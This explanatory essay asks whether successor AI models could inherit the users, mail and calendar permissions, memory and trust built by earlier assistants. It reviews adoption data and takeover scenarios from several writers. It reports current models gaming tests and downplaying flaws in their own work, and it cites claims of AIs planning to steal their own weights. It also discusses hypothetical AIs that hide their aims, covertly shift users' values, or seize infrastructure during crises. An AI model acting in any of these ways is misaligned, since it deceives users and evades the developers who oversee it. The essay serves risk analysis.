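# Whether more capable AI systems will inherit the influence that today's assistants have built

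## What an influence channel is and what happens to it when the model changes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue and answer text. Developers replace these models several times a year, usually without the user having to do anything. The app, the account and the list of past conversations stay the same, but a different model answers.

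If a developer replaces the model behind an assistant that a billion people consult, the new model will be answering all of them the next morning, often with access to their mail and to notes about them. Some writers on AI risk argue that a later, more capable system with aims of its own could use the influence that today's assistants have built, even if today's models have no aims. Others answer that this influence is easily lost, because users leave, firms revoke permissions, and people notice when a new model behaves oddly. Part of this dispute is a factual question about what passes from one model to the next.

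An *influence channel* is any standing arrangement through which an AI system's outputs change what people believe or do, or what other software does. Examples include a person's habit of asking the same assistant every morning and an assistant's permission to send email, but not a single persuasive answer. The system doesn't have to intend anything. Similarly, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, leaves open whether an AI agent can hold a justified belief and looks at the effect the agent has through its interactions with people and other agents.

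A *successor model* is a newer model that replaces an older one in the same product or workflow. *Inheritance* means that the successor receives the older model's users, permissions, stored data or trust without earning them.

### Model, product, developer and platform

A phrase like "ChatGPT's influence" conflates four things. The *model* is a set of trained weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to any input. The *product* is the app, account, brand, settings and stored conversations that the user deals with. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and, in ChatGPT's case, runs the product. The *platform* is whatever delivers the product to the user, such as a phone's operating system, an app store or an office suite.

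One product can offer several models at once. According to OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, people on the free and Go plans get a model named GPT-5.6 Luna, while other subscribers can use GPT-6 Sol and, on some plans, GPT-6 Pro. Even people on the same plan may have different default models. In October 2026 OpenAI noted that some Plus and Pro users might see GPT-6.1 Terra in the default presets of ChatGPT's Work mode where others see GPT-6.1 Sol. ChatGPT's billion users therefore move to new models in groups, at different times, and not all to the same model.

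A developer can also retire a model from one product and keep it available elsewhere. Firms reach models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model and get an answer back. When OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on June 26, 2026, it let existing conversations continue with GPT-5.5 and left the API as it was. In ChatGPT, OpenAI switches every user to the new model. A firm whose software calls a particular model by name keeps that model until its own engineers change the name or the developer shuts the model down, so the firm at least has a chance to test the successor before it takes over.

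Platforms that build AI into their software can also decide which model people use. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that, in a survey of US small-business owners by the bank Goldman Sachs, 86% of those who use AI used standalone chatbots and 54% used AI features inside other software, such as the accounting program QuickBooks or Microsoft 365. An owner in the second group may have no account with any AI developer. She deals with the maker of the accounting program, which can change the model behind the feature without changing anything she sees.

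### The kinds of channel

The simplest kind is *reach*, which is how many people and programs an assistant's outputs get to, and how often. The other kinds require reach, but reach alone is weak evidence of whether anyone acts on what they read.

*Trust* is the belief that an assistant is competent and acts in the user's interest. *Reliance* is acting on its output, whether or not one claims to trust it. The two don't always go together. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude and found that some people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unaltered. Some users who had sent messages the assistant drafted came back with regrets, writing phrases such as "it wasn't me". They relied on the assistant completely when they sent the messages, but any trust they had in it did not last.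 A person can also trust an assistant without relying on it, for example by thinking its medical answers excellent but still doing only what the doctor advises.

*Epistemic dependence* is harder to define, because some of it is ordinary. Marchal and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Hardwig, who pointed out in 1985 that nobody has the time, ability or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. The concern here is narrower: a person can no longer check or form a belief without the assistant, or no longer bothers to. Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and they count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Lost skills also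 matter when the model changes, because someone who can still check an answer has a chance of noticing that the successor is worse than its predecessor, while someone who cannot will rely on it just as much.

Assistants also hold *stored knowledge of users* in past conversations, uploaded files, standing instructions and persistent memory (information about a user that an assistant keeps and uses across conversations).

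*Integration* is how extensively an assistant is connected to the data, tools and procedures that people work with, and it consists largely of permissions. In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues wrote that future agents would probably gain wider access to a user's email, calendar and documents. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run all the time and watch connected mail and calendars for changes the user may have missed, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). With permission, a dot can sign in to websites with stored passwords. It can also pay for purchases, but the user confirms every payment. Someone reading a wrong summary of an email may still catch the error, whereas a wrong step inside a logged-in account has taken effect by the time anyone looks.

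*Code already running* is unusual because it no longer depends on a model. A script that an assistant wrote last spring still does the same thing, even if a new model has replaced the one that wrote it. The new model inherits at most the job of maintaining the script.

### One worker, one change of model

Suppose a firm with 300 employees bought an assistant for its staff a year ago. The firm's administrator connected it to the company's mail and calendars. One employee, who coordinates deliveries, uses it to read incoming mail and draft replies. In the first weeks she rewrote most of the drafts. Since then the assistant has stored many details, including that her manager wants the figures first, that one supplier tends to deliver late, and that she signs with her first name. She now reads only the first line of a draft before sending it.

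On a Thursday night the provider changes the model. She may get a notice, but the change doesn't require her consent. OpenAI handles changes in much this way. When it retired GPT-4o and other models from ChatGPT, it moved existing conversations and projects to newer models by default. After a later change, it told users on a help page that older chats now ran on equivalents from the GPT-5.5 family and that "outputs may differ" when they continued them. The page also lists memory and custom instructions among the features that work with the new model.

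On Friday morning the supplier who is running late writes to ask for another week. The software collects the message, the calendar, the stored notes on this supplier and the worker's standing instructions, and passes them to the model as text. Much survives the change of model because the notes are stored in the product, outside the model's weights, and any model that can read text can use them. The new model drafts a friendly acceptance, and the worker reads the opening line and sends it. The old model used to point out when a delay would conflict with another project, and the new one may do that better or not at all.

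Her habit is based on a year of drafts from a model that has since been replaced. On the new model's first morning, she gave its work the same light review that she had given the old model's only after months of use.

| What the old model had | After the change | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| Account and subscription | Same | The firm's, when it bought the product |
| Access to mail and calendar | Same until someone revokes it | The administrator gave it; the provider ties it to the product, whatever the model |
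| A year of memory and standing instructions | Same text, though the new model may use it differently | The provider's |
| Half-finished conversations | Continue with the new model | The provider's |
| The worker's habit of sending after a glance | Same, at least at first | Nobody's |
| Tone and length of the drafts | May change | The developer's, through training |
| Abilities and typical mistakes | May change in either direction | Partly the developer's, since training also has effects that nobody planned |
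| Her liking for the old model | May turn into annoyance with the new one | Nobody's |

When the model changes, an influence channel keeps the parts that belong to the product or the worker, but the parts that come from training may change. Tone can change even when the model keeps its name. A copy of OpenAI's release notes, *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring*, records a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that changed the tone of its follow-ups and cut back on teasing phrases.

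The firm can delay the change somewhat. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, an administrator can switch on older models for a transition period if a workflow still depends on one, until those models reach their retirement dates. Business customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, 2026, when OpenAI removed it from every plan. An individual subscriber has less control. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a user on the Plus plan reported that the model had vanished from the menu although a help page promised paying users 90 more days of it. This is one person's account, and a fault or misunderstanding may explain it, but the subscriber still had no way to keep the old model.

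The habit and the permission matter most in this example. The administrator decided on mail access once, with some model in mind, and could make that decision again, but nobody ever decided that a glance was enough for the new model's drafts.

### What the usage figures measure

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to figures OpenAI gave at a press briefing on December 2, 2026, as reported by Mediasat. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that these figures count people, not questions, so someone who asked for one recipe counts as much as someone who asks questions every day. The total also doesn't show whether the people who talked to GPT-4o in January are the same people who talk to its successors now.

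For firms, the steadiest series comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a pool of 1.2 million. In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of US employer businesses had used AI, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But the question has changed over the series, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes three versions. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails, so the delivery coordinator's firm could truthfully have answered no. The Bureau then began to ask about "any of its business functions", and from October 19, 2026 it replaced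 "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results after that switch, though nobody has shown that the new name was the cause.

The quarter of firms that use AI also employ more than a quarter of workers, because larger firms are more likely to use it. Willison's chart shows use at about 41% among firms with 250 or more employees and 23% among those with one to four. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) put the share of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 at 18%, or 32% when weighted by employment. Surveys of individuals give higher figures still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about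 41% of respondents said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

None of these rates measures how much people rely on the output, and the surveys that come closer to measuring reliance find much less of it than the rates might suggest. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of their firms used AI, yet the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. This is evidence that firms do not yet depend heavily on AI, but it is weaker evidence about influence, because an assistant can change which supplier a manager chooses without changing the firm's measured productivity.

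The Goldman Sachs survey shows the same gap among small firms. Of the 2,473 owners who answered, 86% used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All of them were graduates of the bank's own training programme, so they are hardly typical. About 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on employee use. In those firms, what an assistant may read and do probably depends on the permissions each employee once granted, and those permissions stay in force when the model changes.

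## The case that later systems will inherit today's channels

The delivery coordinator's new model used the notes and mail access it inherited to draft replies, as the old one had. The argument that this pattern is dangerous concerns some later replacement, one with other uses for what it receives. In numbered steps it runs like this:

1. AI assistants are gaining reach, and people and firms are coming to rely on them.
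2. Much of this influence belongs to the product, or to the assistant's role in someone's work, and not to one set of weights.
3. Developers put each successor model into the same role, and most users make no new decision when that happens.
4. At some point a successor will have stable goals, meaning aims that it pursues consistently across conversations, tasks and time, and these will differ from what its users want.
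5. The channels will still be open then, because nobody will have noticed the goals in time or because closing the channels will cost too much.
6. That successor will therefore begin with influence that it did not have to build.

The argument doesn't require today's models to have goals. It also doesn't establish how much harm the successor could do, since a system can start with a lot of influence and still have too little to resist people who want to stop it.

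The influence a system starts with matters because many of the ways AI could cause serious harm depend on people's actions. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls influence over humans "foundational" to other risks, such as a model's weights leaving the developer's computers, because getting a person to do something is often the critical step. A system that takes over a popular assistant would not first have to find people and win them over, because it would have users who already ask it what to do.

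### Which premises are observed and which are forecasts

The reach of today's assistants is documented, and so is the practice of replacing models while keeping users' stored text and settings. There is less evidence that people rely on the assistants, because usage figures barely measure reliance. OpenAI's help pages can't show whether users' trust and habits also survive a change of model.

This case relies on two forecasts, that a successor will have stable goals of its own and that the channels will still be open when it does. The closest current evidence on goals is how models behave under testing. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or playing down problems in their own work. The author thinks this increasingly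 resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, but describes the misbehaviour so far as "still somewhat incoherent". So training does produce tendencies that nobody intended, but they are far from an aim that holds steady for months across millions of users, and a system that cared only about its scores might have little use for those users' trust. The author also describes ways fitness-seeking could lead to human disempowerment, but calls that analysis speculative.

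The argument needs only one such successor, which makes it somewhat stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that each replacement had a 1% chance of bringing in a model with undetected goals of this kind. Over 50 replacements, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. But nobody has measured the real chance, and the calculation treats replacements as independent, which they are not. A developer that builds each model with much the same methods could avoid the problem all 50 times or repeat it many times in a row.

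### How useful systems gain influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), written before ChatGPT, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how an AI system might gain power by being helpful. Training tries out a vast number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that perform well. A policy that understands the world and seeks influence for itself will also perform well, because performing well is a good way to be given more to do. Training therefore can't easily separate it from a policy that just does what people want.

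Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He took some comfort in the fact that developers improve models in small steps, because they might reach a model that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to be useful. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

In Christiano's account, these systems at first look as harmless as possible. They provide services, try to make people happy, and offer sensible policy recommendations so that more people consult them. Small failures occur and people fix them. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and from then on the systems have less reason to behave. Christiano expected such a failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would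 be hardest.

Those systems earn their own influence, but a successor that inherited influence could skip that stage. Models without aims could do the years of useful work, and a model with aims could then replace them. Inheritance would also remove a safeguard. People who watch one system for years have some chance of discovering its aims, but if an assistant changed models last night, its good record was mostly earned by earlier models.

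In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described what he considered the most likely route to catastrophe. In this scenario, AI systems are "extremely broadly deployed" before anything goes wrong. They run warehouses, factories and data centres, write the large majority of code, make most trades, and advise the humans who remain in these fields. They also do most of the work of monitoring other AI systems, whose decisions are too fast for humans to follow. He pointed out that something which doubles every year doesn't take long (about ten years) to go from billions of dollars of economic impact to trillions.

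Christiano didn't think the world had reached this point. Asked to imagine every deep-learning system of early 2023 turning against people at once, he answered that humanity would probably be fine. He also didn't regard broad deployment as a sign that things had gone wrong. He expected AI systems to become collectively able to take over even in his optimistic futures, which differ from the bad ones in that the systems wouldn't try to.

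Many AI systems might start pursuing an unwanted aim at the same time because a developer can replace the models in many roles with a single new one within days. If those roles include checking the work of other AI systems, the system doing the work and the one checking it could both have that aim.

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading language model, describes an "assistant bot" that is highly competent on everyday questions, where users soon find out whether the answer was right. Because of this record, they also turn to it on questions where they can't check the answer. They expect it to know better than their friends, let it summarise the news for them, and become locked in to the product. When a new model replaces the one behind the assistant, their trust passes to a system that didn't give the answers they were able to check.

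Barnes thought that brief contact with an AI would rarely change anyone's mind, since attempts at mass political persuasion have had small effects and people have probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers. In her view, existing persuasion is limited by how much time a persuader can spend with each person. A spouse or close friend has far more effect than an advertisement, and an assistant can spend as many hours with each user as a friend would. *Artificial Influence* (2023) similarly forecasts that human-like AI systems will form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result.

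In Barnes's central scenario, people are "pretty locked-in" to their assistants after five years. Developers improve these assistants largely from user feedback, so the assistants learn to give strong arguments for what the user already thinks and weak ones for the other side. After ten years, the assistants understand much more than anyone can get them to disclose, and the world is on course for an ordinary alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue something other than what people intended.

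She gave a 30% chance that an assistant of this kind would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up". She also thought persuasion, as a separate threat, was perhaps ten times smaller than the standard alignment problem. Her essay therefore gives more support to the claim that people become attached to a product than to the claim that a successor will exploit them.

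### Why the channels may be hard to close

None of this would matter much if people could switch off a dangerous system as soon as they recognised it. Officials at the British Foreign Office put that question to Oliver Sourbut, who gave his answer in the essay *Can’t we just unplug it?*. He names six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- **Rapidity:** the system gains power faster than people can react.
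- **Imperceptibility:** people don't notice its power, or its harmful ends, until too late.
- **Robustness:** it has backups, so no single plug exists.
- **Dependence:** switching it off would destroy other things that people value.
- **Defence:** it can act against those who try, or deter them from trying.
- **Expansionism:** it copies itself or grows, which often brings the other properties with it.

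A system doesn't need all six, and enough of any one may be sufficient. Sourbut deliberately focuses on mechanics rather than motives, so his list applies to banks and invasive weeds as well as to AI.

Sourbut compares dependence to a bank that is too big to fail. Closing such a bank damages everything built on it, so closing it is less attractive in the first place. The damage also falls on particular people, who will resist. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" would be, and compares the difficulty with climate policy, where people still haven't agreed about energy even though some harms are fairly clear.

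He expected the first real obstacles to switching off AI to come from dependence, perhaps as much emotional as economic. He also expected some people to resist out of concern for the AI systems' welfare. He thought this concern was misplaced for near-future systems, though he added that nobody knows. He therefore saw large risks in letting people regard AI systems as pets, friends or partners, even if those particular systems were harmless.

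Users' dependence is easier for a new model to inherit than most other items on the list. A model's speed and how hard it is to detect depend on its own abilities, but it gains its users' dependence on the day it takes over. It also gains the backup servers, which run whatever model the developer loads. The dependence and the servers protect the service more than the model, though. A developer that still has the old model and can restore it can remove a bad successor without switching off anything people need.

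A commenter under the essay describes the inheritance scenario explicitly. Humanity first becomes economically and emotionally dependent on many separate narrow AI systems. Shutting them down becomes unthinkable, even if everyone accepts a 1% chance that something will use them to cause human extinction. A general AI then emerges within one of them, perhaps a language model, and comes to "inherit this infrastructure". It links the systems together and waits until a nuclear war, a pandemic or civil wars in several rich countries have left people vulnerable. After that, people do much of its work for it. In the commenter's example, the public agrees to build a suspicious robot factory because its experts, unaware that the AI has influenced them, insist that the factory is needed to defeat Russia.

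The commenter finds this far more likely than a general AI that appears first and then sets out to make people dependent. Events so far fit the commenter's order in one respect, since a billion people took up assistants before anyone had shown that a model pursued stable goals of its own. The claim that the AI then links the systems together is harder to accept, because a new OpenAI model receives ChatGPT's users, not Gemini's. One successor inherits at most one developer's channels and would have to win or seize the rest.

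A reply in the same thread calls the scenario plausible and suggests others. An AI might seize computers directly and ignore the existing assistants, or it might hide its aims while people come to depend on it, much as in Christiano's account. Or people's attachment to harmless AI systems might carry over to later ones and make it harder to agree on limits for them. In that last case, later systems would inherit goodwill towards AI in general, which could protect a dangerous system even if its developer had no previous users.

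*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, explains why dependence on AI might keep growing until a more capable system arrives. Once some firms let AI set the pace of their operations, their competitors need AI to keep up, and the faster pace then requires more AI. The systems start with emails and administrative tasks, move on to whole projects and departments, and end up managing supply chains that no human could manage. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. The paper compares the result to the power grid, which a country could in principle switch off, but only with immense harm. Each handover is a sensible decision that saves time or money, so no one has to seize control for this to happen.

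The claim that firms will move from one stage to the next is a prediction about competition, which Hendrycks and colleagues support in that passage with reasoning and analogy but no measurements. The delivery coordinator's firm is at the email stage, and the four-country survey of executives suggests that few firms had gone far beyond it.

### Losing influence without any single successor

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without any AI system wanting anything. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason is that all three have always needed human work and thought to function.

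For more than a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they mostly have money because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work, by default most of the money no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Beliefs and customs have also always needed people to hold them and pass them on, and those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out too. That limit weakens once AI systems can also produce and spread ideas.

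Reliance on AI then reinforces itself in two ways. First, within the economy, people who expect AI to take over a kind of work stop training for it, and the resulting skill shortage gives firms another reason to use AI. Second, power in one of the three systems brings power in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, citizens come to depend on the state while it no longer needs their taxes.

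Kulveit and colleagues state that gradual disempowerment doesn't require deliberate action by AI systems, or even systems that count as agents. People and institutions only have to follow their own incentives, and every AI system involved might do exactly what its operator asked. In the inheritance argument, by contrast, the danger comes entirely from the successor's aims, so a well-behaved successor does no harm as long as it stays in place. In gradual disempowerment, a well-behaved successor may even speed up the process, because people will hand more work to a system that causes no trouble.

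The two scenarios also differ in where the influence ends up. A system that inherits it holds it and can direct it towards an aim. In gradual disempowerment, nobody needs to hold the influence, which passes to markets and bureaucracies that run without much human involvement. Evidence for one scenario is therefore poor evidence for the other. A fall in workers' share of income wouldn't show that any model has goals, nor would catching a model pursuing its own goals show that states can do without their citizens.

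Gradual disempowerment and inheritance could still combine. The more work and judgement people hand over to AI systems, the more a single successor would receive, and the fewer people would have the position or skill to take it back. Anyone who believes the account of gradual disempowerment and also accepts the inheritance argument's forecast about goals has reason to give that argument more weight.

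Kulveit and colleagues also report a case in which later models evidently picked up habits from an earlier one with which they shared no product, users, permissions or memory. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, can now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, and developers usually train this behaviour out of their public models.

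### Shifting values without taking over

Most of these accounts end with people losing control. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, instead considers an AI with unusual values that is too weak to take over the world. It argues that such an AI would often do better to promote its values openly, as people do, than to hide them and wait, which is the usual answer in writing on AI risk.

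The example is an AI that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a logo with that pattern and attach it to a popular cause, or coin a slang word and use it until others picked it up. If it were "in the business of talking to billions of people every day", it could take its values for granted in conversation or imply that admired people share them. Tastes change a great deal anyway, including those in moustaches, opera and the number of children people want.

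The argument relies on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Taking over the whole world might bring control of the whole future, but the chance of success is slim. Gaining 1% of the world's influence is far easier and might bring control of about 1% of the future in expectation. If total control brings no special extra benefit, an AI has no general reason to risk everything for it.

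The essay's most powerful case involves an AI that starts with a billion listeners. Today, such an AI can only have got them from its predecessors, so the case depends on inheritance, though the essay doesn't name it. The case also makes the inherited channels matter sooner, because a successor that only wanted to change what people like would need an audience, but not access to anyone's mail or a society that can't switch it off. The audience is the part of the argument with the best evidence.

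On the other hand, an AI that promotes its values openly is much easier to notice than one that hides them and waits for an opportunity, so the author concludes that we might expect less scheming. It is also uncertain whether open promotion would do harm. If people enjoy talking to one another and their symbols slowly come to satisfy some obscure wish of an AI, everyone may be better off. A commenter replies that this depends on how much the AI wants, because making a few stripes would be little trouble for people, but spending all their time making stripes would be a far greater burden. The author acknowledges that the idea was "just a thought" and not worked out at length.

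## The case that inherited channels will matter little

An AI that only wanted to spread a taste for red stripes would need little more than an audience. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a far more capable system, which sceptics can argue would find its own audience or do without one. Sceptics can also point out that firms own the channels, users can leave, and societies have often fought over new technology.

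### A dangerous system could build its own reach

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes the standard argument for AI risk before disputing it. In that argument, superhuman AI takes control through its own abilities. It may do so quickly, by designing new technology, scheming or improving itself, or gradually, because it gains power and resources more easily than people do. Neither route requires the AI to inherit an earlier assistant's users.

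A system that can win a following or break into computers by itself doesn't need inherited influence, and people can probably stop a weaker one, whatever it inherited. Sourbut accepts part of this argument. Replying to the commenter under *Can’t we just unplug it?*, he allowed for an AI that seizes computers directly.

The reply is that there may be a stage at which models can do serious harm through channels they have inherited but can't yet do the same harm without them. Inheritance hardly matters if developers get through this stage in a month, but if they take a year, they will replace their models several times in the meantime, and each new model could inherit its predecessor's channels.

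Sourbut's essay gives a reason to expect a stage when people depend on AI systems that cannot yet do without that dependence. Developers competing for market share have a clear incentive to build systems that people depend on. They have much less reason to build systems that defend themselves or spread, and he thinks those properties will more likely arrive after an AI that has general abilities and understands its own situation. This is an expectation based on incentives, and a sudden jump in ability could make the stage very short.

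Both sides are therefore arguing about a channel's *counterfactual value*, which is how much more influence a system has with the channel than it would have without it. Another measure of this value is the extra time or ability the system would need to build the same influence from scratch.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a model that helps to estimate it. A person consults an advisor that can only send messages. The *influence coefficient*, ε, is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows those messages. If ε is 0.3, the person does what the advisor directs 30% of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round, ε changes:

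εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades without further encouragement. Oberman measures the advisor's power by its "counterfactual deviation", the most its messages could change the person's actions and circumstances compared with having no advisor. The advisor can't change the probability of any outcome by more than ε in a single round, but small changes can add up over many rounds.

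The value of an inherited channel is the advantage it gives a successor over an identical model that starts at an ε of zero. Suppose that reliance never fades and that each day's messages close 2% of the remaining gap between ε and 1. A model starting from zero then needs 35 days to reach an ε of 0.5, so inheriting that level saves the successor five weeks. A more persuasive model that closes 10% of the gap each day needs only seven days, so the sceptics are right that the same inheritance is worth less to a more capable system.

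But this calculation assumes that the newcomer already has a user who talks to it every day. Even a very persuasive model can't build reliance if nobody uses it. Inheriting an audience may therefore matter more than inheriting trust. A capable system could perhaps steal an audience by breaking into another company's product, but a break-in is more likely to alarm someone than a scheduled update.

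Experiments could replace these invented numbers. Researchers could give two groups of people the same new model, one inside the assistant they already use and the other as an unfamiliar product. They would count how often people in each group followed harmless advice that differed from their own plans, and how long the second group took to follow it as often as the first. To measure the effect of permissions, testers could ask a model to get a supplier to change a delivery date, once with access to a company's mailbox and once with a new email account, and compare how well it did. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a change of model.

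### Firms own the channels and people decide on each replacement

A successor doesn't own anything it inherits. The user can close the account, the firm's administrator can revoke access to the mail, and the developer controls the servers and the weights, all under contracts and laws. Rival developers would gladly publicise a competitor's failure and take its customers. A model may also receive different permissions in different places because laws vary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) contrasts the European Union's stricter AI laws and China's binding rules with the largely voluntary American approach.

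Replacing an assistant's model also requires a company to decide to do it on a particular date. The company can test the new model beforehand, release it to a few users, and restore the old one if something goes wrong. A slow drift towards dependence has no obvious moment at which to stop it, so a sceptic would consider inheritance one of the easier AI risks to control.

Proponents can answer that the people who decide whether to close a channel profit from keeping it open. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that today's most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres and that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. It also claims that when companies observed AIs planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example by saying the AI was too incompetent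 to succeed.

This reply is a stronger objection to shutting down a service than to restoring last month's model, because customers who get the old model back keep paying. Some of the reasons for dismissing an incident may also have been good, since a contrived test can produce behaviour that wouldn't occur elsewhere. The part of the reply that still holds is that the company must first recognise that something is wrong, and it has no reason to restore the old model if the successor behaves well in testing.

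Competition and law do little to prevent inheritance within one company, because a developer can lawfully give its new model all its users.

### Users may leave when the service turns bad

People rely on an assistant because it helps them, so they have a reason to stop if its successor starts to work against them. The successor then loses its inherited influence by misusing it, as a shopkeeper loses a good reputation by cheating customers.

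Misuse is harder to hide when it reaches more people. Suppose, again for illustration, that one user in a thousand would notice a given piece of harmful advice. If an assistant gives that advice to 10,000 people, about ten will notice, and the chance that nobody does is below 0.01%. With only 100 people, that chance is 90%. The calculation assumes that users judge independently, and someone who does notice may take the advice for an ordinary mistake. Even so, a system would run a far greater risk of detection by misleading everyone than by misleading a few people whose decisions matter. The harm a successor to ChatGPT could do in secret therefore depends less on inheriting a billion users than on whether they include those few people.

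Another answer to the sceptics comes from Oberman's model, in which a message can build reliance while advising exactly what the person was going to do anyway. A successor could give such advice for months and become more influential without giving anyone cause for complaint. Checking how far each message moves the person from their own plans wouldn't reveal the growing influence, because these messages don't change those plans.

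However, the model leaves out what the sceptics care about most, which is that a message can damage reliance. In the model, an advisor who gives terrible advice only stops building reliance, which then fades at the usual rate δ, so the advisor loses no more influence than by giving dull advice. Oberman calls this part of the model "deliberately a caricature". The model also omits people who take in the advice and then form a different plan. It shows how an advisor could build influence unnoticed, but it can't show that the influence would survive an obvious betrayal.

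Some evidence suggests that people extend trust to work they haven't seen. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants first compared the decisions that AI advisors recommended and the reasons they gave. They then chose advisors for new tasks without seeing how the advisors would handle them, and could also decline AI help. They relied on impressions from the earlier answers, and their preferences moved towards advisors whose recommended decisions matched their own values. A successor could therefore benefit from its predecessor's good answers when users give it new kinds of work. But people who choose an advisor because of earlier answers may not stay with it after it has done harm.

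A successor may also need to use the channel only once. In Christiano's account, automated systems fail together during a crisis, and by then it no longer matters whether people would consult them again. Permissions suit a single use better than advice does, because an agent with access to a logged-in account can act before anyone has decided whether to trust it.

### Societies resist and redirect technology

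Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. Society is a passive onlooker in these scenarios, although people have often organised against disruptive technology.

People act partly on what they believe is happening, so beliefs about AI could change its course. Even a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. People who feel they are losing a freedom often try to get it back, and some organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in strikes by writers, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. He adds that many of the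 workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

He calls the possible result a "social singularity", in which people expect AI to reach a decisive threshold and respond powerfully enough to change how it develops before it gets there. He doesn't claim this will necessarily happen. He notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

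His complaint about missing feedback is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do include ways people correct their institutions, but they expect these to weaken once AI replaces the human work that makes them effective. A strike puts pressure on an employer because the employer needs the strikers' work, so a list of past strikes doesn't refute this prediction. A critic would have to show that people could still apply pressure after employers and states had stopped needing their work.

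The critique is stronger on timing and conflict. People won't lose all their bargaining power at once, and they could use it early, while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues discuss open conflict only in passing and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain a revolt. He also doubts their suggestion that the outcome would be "global and permanent", because countries' institutions differ so much.

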